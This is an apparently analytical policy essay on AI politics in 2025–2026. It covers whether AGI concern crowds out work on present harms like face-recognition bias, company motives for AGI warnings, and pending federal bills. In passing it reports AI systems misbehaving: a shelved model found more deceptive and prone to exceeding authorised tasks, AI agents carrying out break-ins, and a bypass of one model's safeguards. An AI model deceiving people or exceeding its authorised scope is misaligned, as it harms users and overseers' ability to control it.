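To establish the last premise, a critic would need to identify a protection that people would have had if lawmakers had thought less about AGI. The history of face recognition offers little support. Members of both parties were calling for limits on government use in 2019, and Ted Lieu sponsored a bill to restrict police use in 2022. Congress had passed no such limits by March 2023, when the pause letter made AGI a public issue, so concern about AGI was not the cause of the delay up to then. The earlier obstacles, including police opposition and disagreement between the parties, probably explain much of the delay since.

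A better example for the critics comes from Britain, where a public body with a limited staff openly dropped one subject to concentrate on another. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

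Even this case supports only part of the argument. The dangers that replaced bias among the institute's priorities were not mainly about AGI, since criminals can misuse current models for cyberattacks. The institute had no power over the police, and nobody lost legal protection when its priorities changed. British work on bias continued at a different institution, the National Physical Laboratory, and the same government published its findings on bias in police face recognition that December.

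Myers West's complaint about audits suggests that concern about AGI could weaken protection against present harms without reducing the number of hearings or bills about them. Lawmakers who fear catastrophe might come to think of AI regulation as a matter of testing models, and so require an audit of face-recognition software where they would otherwise have banned police from using it. This is plausible, but audits also appeal to legislators who want to avoid a fight with the police or the industry, and she gives no case in which concern about AGI made the difference.

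### The same complaint in reverse

By the same reasoning, present harms can distract from AGI. The argument is that lawmakers have limited time, so spending it on deepfakes and electricity bills leaves them less time to prepare for AGI and makes the world less ready.

People who worry about AGI seldom argue that attention to present harms distracts from it. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue for discussing both kinds of harm. *Nature and the machines*, a reply to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial, comes closest to the distraction argument. It accuses the journal of "a serious failure of judgement" for telling people to stop talking about a possible catastrophe without considering what would happen if the journal was wrong. More recently, the Center for American Progress has argued that the threat from automated AI research is too urgent for Congress to wait. Neither the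 reply nor the Center shows that work on present harms caused any delay.

By the same standard, the opposite argument, that concern about present harms draws attention away from AGI, has more support for its second premise but no more for the others. Present harms get more attention than AGI in Sweden, in the state committees and in federal law, but there is little sign that this came at AGI's expense. House Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a bill on data centres before the 2026 elections, but he opposes a moratorium, so he would have been unlikely to give that time to Sanders's ban instead.

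The Obama administration provides the best evidence that present harms can draw attention away from long-term risks. In its 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council deliberately put visible problems ahead of long-term ones. It is less clear whether this delayed anything useful, because the systems that now worry legislators did not yet exist and the council still wanted research on long-term risks.

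Supporters of the priority argument could reply that even a small delay matters more for AGI, because a mistake might be impossible to correct. That would make displacement worse if it happened, but it is not evidence that displacement happens. The same applies to a critic's argument that wrongful arrests are certain while extinction is not.

### What would show displacement among legislators

Researchers could get better evidence from the public record, which covers most of what legislators do. They could sort hearing transcripts, speeches and bills since 2019 into AGI, present harms, competition with China, other AI topics and everything else. Without the last category, any increase in AGI's share would appear as a decrease for some other part of AI policy, even if legislators had taken the time from highways or farm policy.

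They could then follow individual members. For each one, let Δ*A* be the change in time spent on AGI from one year to the next, and Δ*P* the change in time spent on present harms. The slope *b* in

Δ*P* = *a* + *b* × Δ*A*

would be −1 if every extra hour on AGI replaced an hour on present harms, and zero if AGI took nothing from them. It would be positive if interest in one led to interest in the other. The constant *a* covers changes that affect everyone.

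A positive slope would still not show that work on AGI takes no time from work on present harms. Ted Lieu has sponsored bills on both police face recognition and an AI off switch, perhaps because he cares about anything to do with AI. If many members are like him, the two kinds of work will rise together even where one takes some time from the other. A negative slope could also mislead, for instance if members moved to a committee that handles national security but not civil rights.

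An experiment would avoid this problem. Advocacy groups already brief legislators about superintelligence. If 200 members were willing to attend a briefing with 100 places, the organizers could choose attendees by lot, and researchers could compare what those who attended and those who didn't did over the following year. If the briefed members asked fewer questions about discrimination, sponsored fewer bills on it or assigned fewer staff hours to it, the briefing would be the likely cause. Questions and staff hours would be more useful measures than votes, because Congress rarely votes on AI. Critics could run the same experiment with briefings on wrongful arrests and see whether work on AGI declined.

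Sudden events offer a weaker test. Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 reached all of Congress at once, so there is no unexposed group of members for comparison. Researchers could instead compare committees responsible for frontier models with other committees. If work on present harms fell after the post in the first group but held steady in the second, this would suggest displacement, provided that such work had followed similar trends in both groups before. The midterm elections eight weeks later would complicate the comparison because they disrupted every committee's calendar.

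Funding needs to be counted in a similar way. Foundations publish many of their grants, so researchers could extend Grunewald's figures to 2026. They could also include groups that applied and got nothing, because total funding for established organisations could stay steady even if new ones were not getting funded.

None of these counts would show whether people lost protection. To find out, researchers would have to trace particular measures through committee calendars, successive drafts and interviews with staff. They might find that a committee replaced a session on face recognition with one on superintelligence and never rescheduled the first, or that a bill lost its rules on bias when its sponsors added a section on loss of control. Staff could explain whether AGI was the reason or whether the measure lacked the votes anyway.

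## Do company executives gain from warning about AGI?

Some people who think that fear of AGI distracts lawmakers also think executives spread it for their own benefit. Timnit Gebru made this argument in a Democracy Now! interview on 1 October 2026, two days after AI executives signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. She accused them of marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She also described what was happening as "regulatory capture", in which rules come to serve the industry they should restrain, and said the companies wanted to police themselves to avoid being "liable through existing laws".

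A company could be guilty of only one of these charges. They also conflict to some extent, because a frightening claim that helps sell software may later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew the software was dangerous. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), an article in the American Prospect, suggests another motive, which is that the companies may want to slow down because they are burning through money.

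### Fear as advertising

Warning that AI might take over the world could help executives sell it for routine work such as invoicing, because software that powerful should also be able to handle simpler tasks. According to The New Republic's *Democrats Are Embracing AI for the Dumbest Possible Reason*, companies are trying to build "an aura of inevitability" around AGI, whether people find the prospect scary or exciting. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* argues that even politicians who distrust the industry, including Sanders, have accepted its claims about what AI can do.

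If the warnings are mainly advertising, one would expect executives to talk about their models' power in general terms, keep quiet about specific faults, and warn most loudly when they have something to sell. Publishing faults that put customers off, or holding back a finished product, would be evidence against that explanation.

Some of what executives write reads like sales copy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that political institutions move too slowly for AI. As evidence, he writes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies, a claim that would fit equally well in a prospectus. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market.

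Other disclosures are hard to explain as marketing. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Claiming that a model might one day outwit humanity makes its builders look capable, but few customers want a model that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it probably lost about a month of sales.

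Some of the warnings also predate the companies' products. The Altman warning that Blumenthal read out in 2023 dates from early 2015, before OpenAI existed. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he helped found Anthropic. A reputation for caution has become useful since then. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. He sees this as a way to get competitors to copy those practices, but it is also a commercial advantage that depends on people believing AI is dangerous.

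Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who profits from AI, complains that fearful talk about it does damage, and he seems to think such talk is bad for business. This suggests that fear does not reliably sell AI, since otherwise everyone who profits from AI would have reason to spread it.

### Rules that suit their authors

A company can profit from regulation by making it expensive to follow or by making it weak. Expensive rules hurt small competitors most. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 40 percent. Weak rules help the whole industry because companies can say that the government oversees them, and a weak national law can override stricter state laws.

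Support for licensing, or for costly duties without exemptions, would be evidence that large companies want to keep small ones out. The record is mixed. Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Anthropic endorsed California's frontier-AI law, which does little to exclude small firms because it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Demis Hassabis has proposed something closer to a barrier, a partnership between government and industry to test frontier models, voluntarily at first and later perhaps as a condition of releasing them in the United States.

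Another worry is that the leading companies could form a cartel. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Wimbish and Dayen call this "cartelization", and cite a report in The Information that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a self-regulatory standards organisation. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which is presumably why Amodei says that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

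He also writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slows down alone loses customers, but companies that slow down together keep their positions and may all spend less. The agreement could also be good policy, because the public would benefit if the companies used the time for safety. It would look much more like a cartel if the members enforced it themselves or decided who could join.

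The most informative evidence about regulatory capture is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

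To block a model, the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would rule "without deference" to the department and would have to consider the harm of a block to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

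Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, independent evaluators would check AI models but would not need a licence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, says that a company could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that sets requirements for evaluators. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that without such requirements auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

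Small companies could also afford cheap audits, so the draft is much better evidence that Anthropic was willing to accept weak rules than that it wants rules only the largest companies can meet. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because it would also override state laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter.

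Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research. He attributes its limits on government power to Anthropic's experience of "a capricious executive branch". That experience is a sound reason to involve a judge, since a president could otherwise punish a company by calling its models unsafe, but it does not explain why evaluators should need no licence.

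*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas in bill form, and that the draft bill left out some of what Anthropic would like in law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

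Amodei asked for considerably more in his November essay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes passages in which he calls for government agencies or licensed organisations to test frontier models. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training runs inside a company, as well as public releases, through "a well-defined administrative process". Anthropic may have changed its position after the criticism, or it may ask for more in essays than in bill text. Its next draft should help show which explanation is right.

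Some of the industry's campaign money has gone to fighting safety rules. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that Leading the Future, a $100 million pro-AI political group, first targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state AI safety law. The group's founding donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman has said that his company's newest model may be AGI, and he has also helped pay for a campaign against a legislator who regulates such models. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Sanders has urged Democrats to refuse super PAC money, especially from AI-linked groups.

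### Who answers for the damage

If people come to think of an AI agent as a rogue with a will of its own, they may blame it for a break-in rather than the company that built and ran it. Truthout ran an op-ed by the computer scientist Talia Ringer whose summary warned against letting companies "launder responsibility for tools they created". Three days later, it reprinted Gebru's interview as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026).

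This charge would have strong support if a company told a court that its AI agent was responsible instead of the company, or if it asked Congress for immunity. It would be evidence against the charge if the company accepted blame and did not try to change existing law.

Executives' statements so far give the charge little support. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face as one company's failure. He wants every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it, so he spreads the blame from OpenAI to the rest of the industry rather than shifting it to the machine. Anthropic has acknowledged the misconfiguration behind its own break-ins. In one of the best-known lawsuits over a chatbot, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, blamed ChatGPT for his suicide. OpenAI replied that he had misused it, a defence that moves responsibility to the user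 and has nothing to do with AGI.

Public warnings may even make companies easier to sue. Negligence depends partly on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. If Anthropic's agents later broke into a bank, its lawyers would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

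Anthropic's draft bill partly supports Gebru's charge. It leaves child-safety and civil-rights laws in place, so a rejected job applicant could still sue over biased software. But it would bar every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, and bar state courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks it would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get. The draft would therefore weaken orders that prevent harm more than it would weaken lawsuits for compensation.

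Wimbish and Dayen would rather use existing laws, and Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive. This approach suits harms that companies can pay for, as the commission's action against Rite Aid showed. It is less useful against a catastrophe, because a company that caused a trillion dollars of damage could not pay for it. Lawsuits are also a limited deterrent, since a company can't lose more than it is worth.

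### Money trouble as the reason to slow down

Wimbish and Dayen suspect that money trouble is behind the calls to slow down. They interpret Amodei's remark on television that "the government and the public need to have a stake" in AI as a call for taxpayers' money. West (2026) had already asked a Senate committee in June to prevent a bailout of the industry. Dayen (2026) writes in *The Week AI Blinked?* that investors had become less enthusiastic about AI by mid-October because it was unprofitable.

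Financial strain is a weak explanation for Amodei's warning, because slowing down eases a company's finances only if it lowers costs. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Postponing a training run does not cancel those contracts, and the company needs fast-growing revenue to pay for them. Anthropic was also doing relatively well when Amodei called for a slowdown, with what Karpf describes as two consecutive profitable quarters.

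The idea that executives gain from warning about AGI may fit OpenAI better. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman said on 12 September that the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He cited the work required for safety and alignment, and called it an "ill-advised moment" to list. But a company that expected a poor reception from investors would also want to wait, and safety would be a more flattering reason to give. In Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026), however, Altman said he did not know how anyone could arrive at an estimate such as a 10 percent chance of extinction, which is more careful than he needed to be if he was looking for an excuse.

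Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions because "he is not worried enough to delay going public". He does not think Altman is sincere at all, yet Altman did put off selling shares, so a single costly decision is evidently a poor guide to what an executive believes.

### What the training delay cost and what it bought

On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies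 rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei proposes that a law set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated how much such a wait and two related measures would slow AI down.

| Measure | Median delay, according to the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|
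| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months |

The training delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues during it. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect, and all these figures come from wide ranges of possible outcomes. The group wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, but it still called the essay a step in the right direction.

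An estimate of two or three days is weak evidence about Amodei's sincerity, because a delay can cost a company a lot of money and hardly affect the rest of the world. If a competitor releases a better model during those six weeks, Anthropic could lose many customers, even though dangerous capabilities would arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which could reduce its sales more directly.

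Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the delay if it were a cover for racing ahead. Anthropic has begun to give access to embedded evaluators, who could settle such questions if they were free to publish their findings.

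### What a motive can tell a legislator

If an executive gains from warning about AGI, the warning is weaker evidence of danger, but that doesn't make it evidence of safety, just as a roofer who profits from telling a homeowner that the roof leaks may still be right.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe before she hears from any executive. If executives would be 90 percent likely to warn her whether or not the danger was real, their warning should leave her at 5 percent. If they would be 90 percent likely to warn of a real danger and 60 percent likely to warn of an unreal one, Bayes' rule gives

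(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percent. A warning from someone who loses money by giving it should move her more. If such a person had a 30 percent chance of speaking up about a real danger and only a 3 percent chance otherwise, the same calculation gives about 34 percent.

These figures are invented, and they apply only if the person giving the warning can tell whether the danger is real. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before he received his shares. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Both men showed that they meant what they said, but sincere people can all make the same mistake. Fear of AGI also helps campaign groups raise money.

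Huang and the investors behind Leading the Future profit when governments leave AI alone, so a legislator who ignores Amodei's warnings because of his interests should ignore their reassurances for the same reason.

Motives matter more when a company offers a legislator a bill, because whoever writes the bill chooses the details. Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators shows how much can depend on those details. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that evaluators who sit beside its staff and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them. If investors in Anthropic pay the evaluators as much as its staff earn, the evaluators are hardly independent. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and adds that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it.

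Without guessing what anyone believes, a legislator can check who pays the evaluators, who can stop a dangerous model, which existing laws would lapse and whether an agency could tighten the rules later. Anthropic's draft is weak on most of these points. If she believes Amodei's warnings, she has good reason to ask for a stricter bill than the one his company circulated, and she can quote his second essay in support.

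## How the two positions shape bills, hearings and laws

Writing a strict AI bill is easier than getting Congress to vote on it. Members introduce thousands of bills in each two-year Congress, and most never get out of committee. A bill's sponsors therefore need to get its subject onto the policy agenda, the short list of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time.

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how a subject gets onto the government's agenda in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government. Officials have to recognise a problem, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. Someone has to have a workable proposal ready, which specialists may have been refining for years. Political conditions, such as election results and the public mood, also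 have to be favourable. When all three coincide, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. Advocates with a bill ready then present it as the answer to whatever problem officials are worried about.

Kingdon also distinguished the subjects officials are paying attention to from the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. Congress began paying attention to superintelligence in September 2026 but was not about to make a decision on it.

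The account is easy to fit to events afterwards, because anyone can call the moment favourable if a bill passed and unfavourable if it failed. It is more useful when analysts can identify the missing element without looking at whether the bill passed.

### The Senate forums and the roadmap

In 2023 Congress was interested in AI but had no proposal that many members supported. That autumn Chuck Schumer and three other senators, from both parties, held nine forums with more than 150 experts. The first brought Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang together with union leaders and civil rights advocates. A later one, on "high impact uses" of AI, included Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the industry, and the chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police. Its 16 listed participants did not include anyone police had wrongly arrested after a false match.

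The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its conclusions in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The senators were most specific about funding, asking for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation. They left most of the rules to the Senate's regular committees.

The group asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then design a policy. On discrimination, it asked them to look for gaps in existing law and to explore how AI might affect "some parts of our population differently". Neither request committed anyone to a bill. The group said that AI should not break anti-discrimination laws, but said only that "some" worried about unintended bias.

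Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* found only one mention of existential risk in the roadmap and its accompanying material. The introduction also refers to "potential doomsday scenarios", so that count is slightly low. Still, a forum on such scenarios had very little effect on the final document. If anything displaced civil rights in the roadmap, it was enthusiasm for American innovation.

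Some senators did propose stricter rules. In 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal suggested that a federal agency should license advanced models. In April 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. IBM opposed licensing and preferred to let courts hold companies liable for harm. Romney thought his plan was unlikely to pass that year because Congress moves "as slow as molasses", especially before an election.

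### Autumn 2026: alarm without a vote

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave legislators a recognised problem. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. In early August the government began a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release. In September Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown.

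On 15 September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the testing bill they had introduced a year before. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had also revived the Lieu–Moran bill and the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. All three bills predate Coxon's post, which fits Kingdon's claim that solutions often exist before officials look for them.

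Congress was poorly placed to pass AI legislation. When it returned on 14 September, the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson opposed an emergency session and signalled that the House would do nothing on AI safety before the election, and President Trump was calling the danger a hoax. Democrats disagreed among themselves about whether to ban superintelligence or require only testing and reports. Responsibility for AI was also spread over many committees that seldom work together.

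On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy tried to bypass the Senate calendar by asking for unanimous consent to pass his kill-switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote, but any one senator can block it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Because one objection was enough, the defeat gives almost no indication of how many senators supported the idea.

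Another Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that the Senate passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

The most serious negotiations were between Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 29 September both told Everett and Gold that the talks were at a standstill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

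Legislators could arrange hearings more easily than votes. The witnesses at Hawley's hearing on 30 September included Daniel Kokotajlo and the heads of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside companies while the companies develop models and use them internally. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested that consumer-protection and injury law could already apply to companies whose agents cause damage, but that criminal hacking laws might not, because they usually require proof of intent. Hawley announced a bill to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

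The hearing was about break-ins by AI agents, so there was little reason to expect a witness on wrongful arrests. Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, also used part of her time to ask about fraud and harm to children. Members can raise present harms at a hearing about rogue agents, but the choice of witnesses limits how far they can pursue those harms.

Solender notes that Congress now tends to pass large bipartisan laws after crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun-safety laws of 2021 and 2022. The pandemic had affected almost every voter by then. The break-ins of 2026 frightened people who followed AI closely, but few Americans had lost money or electricity because of them, which may be one reason Johnson could wait.

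### What the federal bills would do

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December 2026. The select-committee plans would give members a place to work on AI but would impose no duties on companies.

| Proposal | Danger it targets | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S.2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Loss of control, use by foreign adversaries, erosion of civil liberties and labour markets | Developers must submit advanced systems to an Energy Department testing programme | Introduced September 2025; no floor vote |
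| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (Lieu–Moran) | Catastrophic harm from systems that escape control | Companies must be able to slow or stop a system, and must obey emergency orders | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | AI that people need to switch off | Companies must have a switch, which they control | Blocked in the Senate, 16 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte–Trahan) | Serious risks from frontier models | Federal rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Introduced July 2026; sponsor planning revisions |
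| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence and its precursors | Ban on superintelligence; pause in advanced AI until a new department writes rules | Unveiled 23 September 2026; no floor vote |
| Select-committee plans | AI in general, or automated AI research | None on companies | Proposed; no committee created |

The "kill switch" bill that made news in July is the Lieu–Moran bill. Kennedy's is a separate Senate proposal, and the two differ mainly in who can order a shutdown. The Lieu–Moran bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order one after consulting the Commerce Department and the intelligence services. Companies that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

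The bill covers a system only if training it took more than $100 million worth of computing. An operator offering it to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and covers a system only if the company offers it to other people. The attack on Hugging Face, which the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill, began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

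The government can already interrupt access to a model in some circumstances. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The episode weakens the claim that the government is powerless, but export law is a poor substitute for an emergency power, because a company that could verify nationality would have kept serving Americans.

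The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further. Companies would have to submit their plans to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing advanced systems, and get its approval before releasing them. The department would also work with the State Department on treaties to ban superintelligence. The proposal divides people who share the sponsors' fears. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, welcomed the Lieu–Moran bill but declined to endorse the ban, asking for "a more measured approach".

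None of the bills in the table would require police to verify a facial recognition match before making an arrest. Members have been working on some present harms separately. On the same Wednesday in October 2026, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

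### What the election changed

On 3 November the Democrats won both the House and the Senate. They take control on 3 January 2027. Bills still pending in the outgoing Congress expire then, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any proposal in the table that doesn't pass in the last weeks of the year. Lieu wants his bill to become law before then.

The majority decides which bills committees consider and which reach the floor, so Johnson will no longer be able to block a vote on AI. But the Democrats expect to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most legislation there needs 60 votes, so they would have to persuade at least four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans, and two-thirds of the House. A new AI law will therefore still need support from Republicans such as Hawley or Moran, and probably from the president.

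In a letter his office published in 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader to have an AI plan ready on their first day. He wanted outside evaluation of models, protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Hickenlooper also wrote about young people who cannot find a first job, families' energy bills and data centres that might use farmers' water. He did not mention algorithmic discrimination, although his state had passed the country's best-known law against it. This letter is one example, but it fits the pattern in Congress, where present harms to a broad group of voters get more attention than discrimination does.

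Lieu privately proposed a House committee on AI before the election. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked for a bipartisan Senate committee in September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Hickenlooper repeated the idea in November. The Center for American Progress prefers a joint committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research. A committee devoted to AI could overcome the division of responsibility that slowed Congress in September. But select committees often cannot send bills to the floor, so the existing committees might still control the legislation.

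The new majority can also issue subpoenas, and its planned investigations cover a wider range of subjects. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, list promised investigations into subjects including AI companies, data centres, Nvidia, and surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration agency. The surveillance inquiries could show how immigration officers use face recognition. But on 23 November Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, which could take time from work on both rogue agents and wrongful arrests.

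Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, announced the day after the election that she would seek to chair the House Science Committee, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026). The committee oversees NIST, whose tests provide the best evidence of bias in face recognition. Lieu became chairman of the Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking House post. He has sponsored bills on police face recognition and the kill switch, and is well placed to press for both. So far, he has talked mostly about the kill switch and a planned bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

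### Rules that governments have adopted for frontier models

While Congress debated, the White House obtained promises from the companies. On 29 September 2026 their executives signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, which says that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and describes "layers of controls and audits". Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

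The deadlines make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary promises, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company that broke its promise would not have broken a statute. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, warned at Hawley's hearing against relying on "empty declarations". Trump was evidently willing to act on AI safety through an agreement with the companies, but not through regulation.

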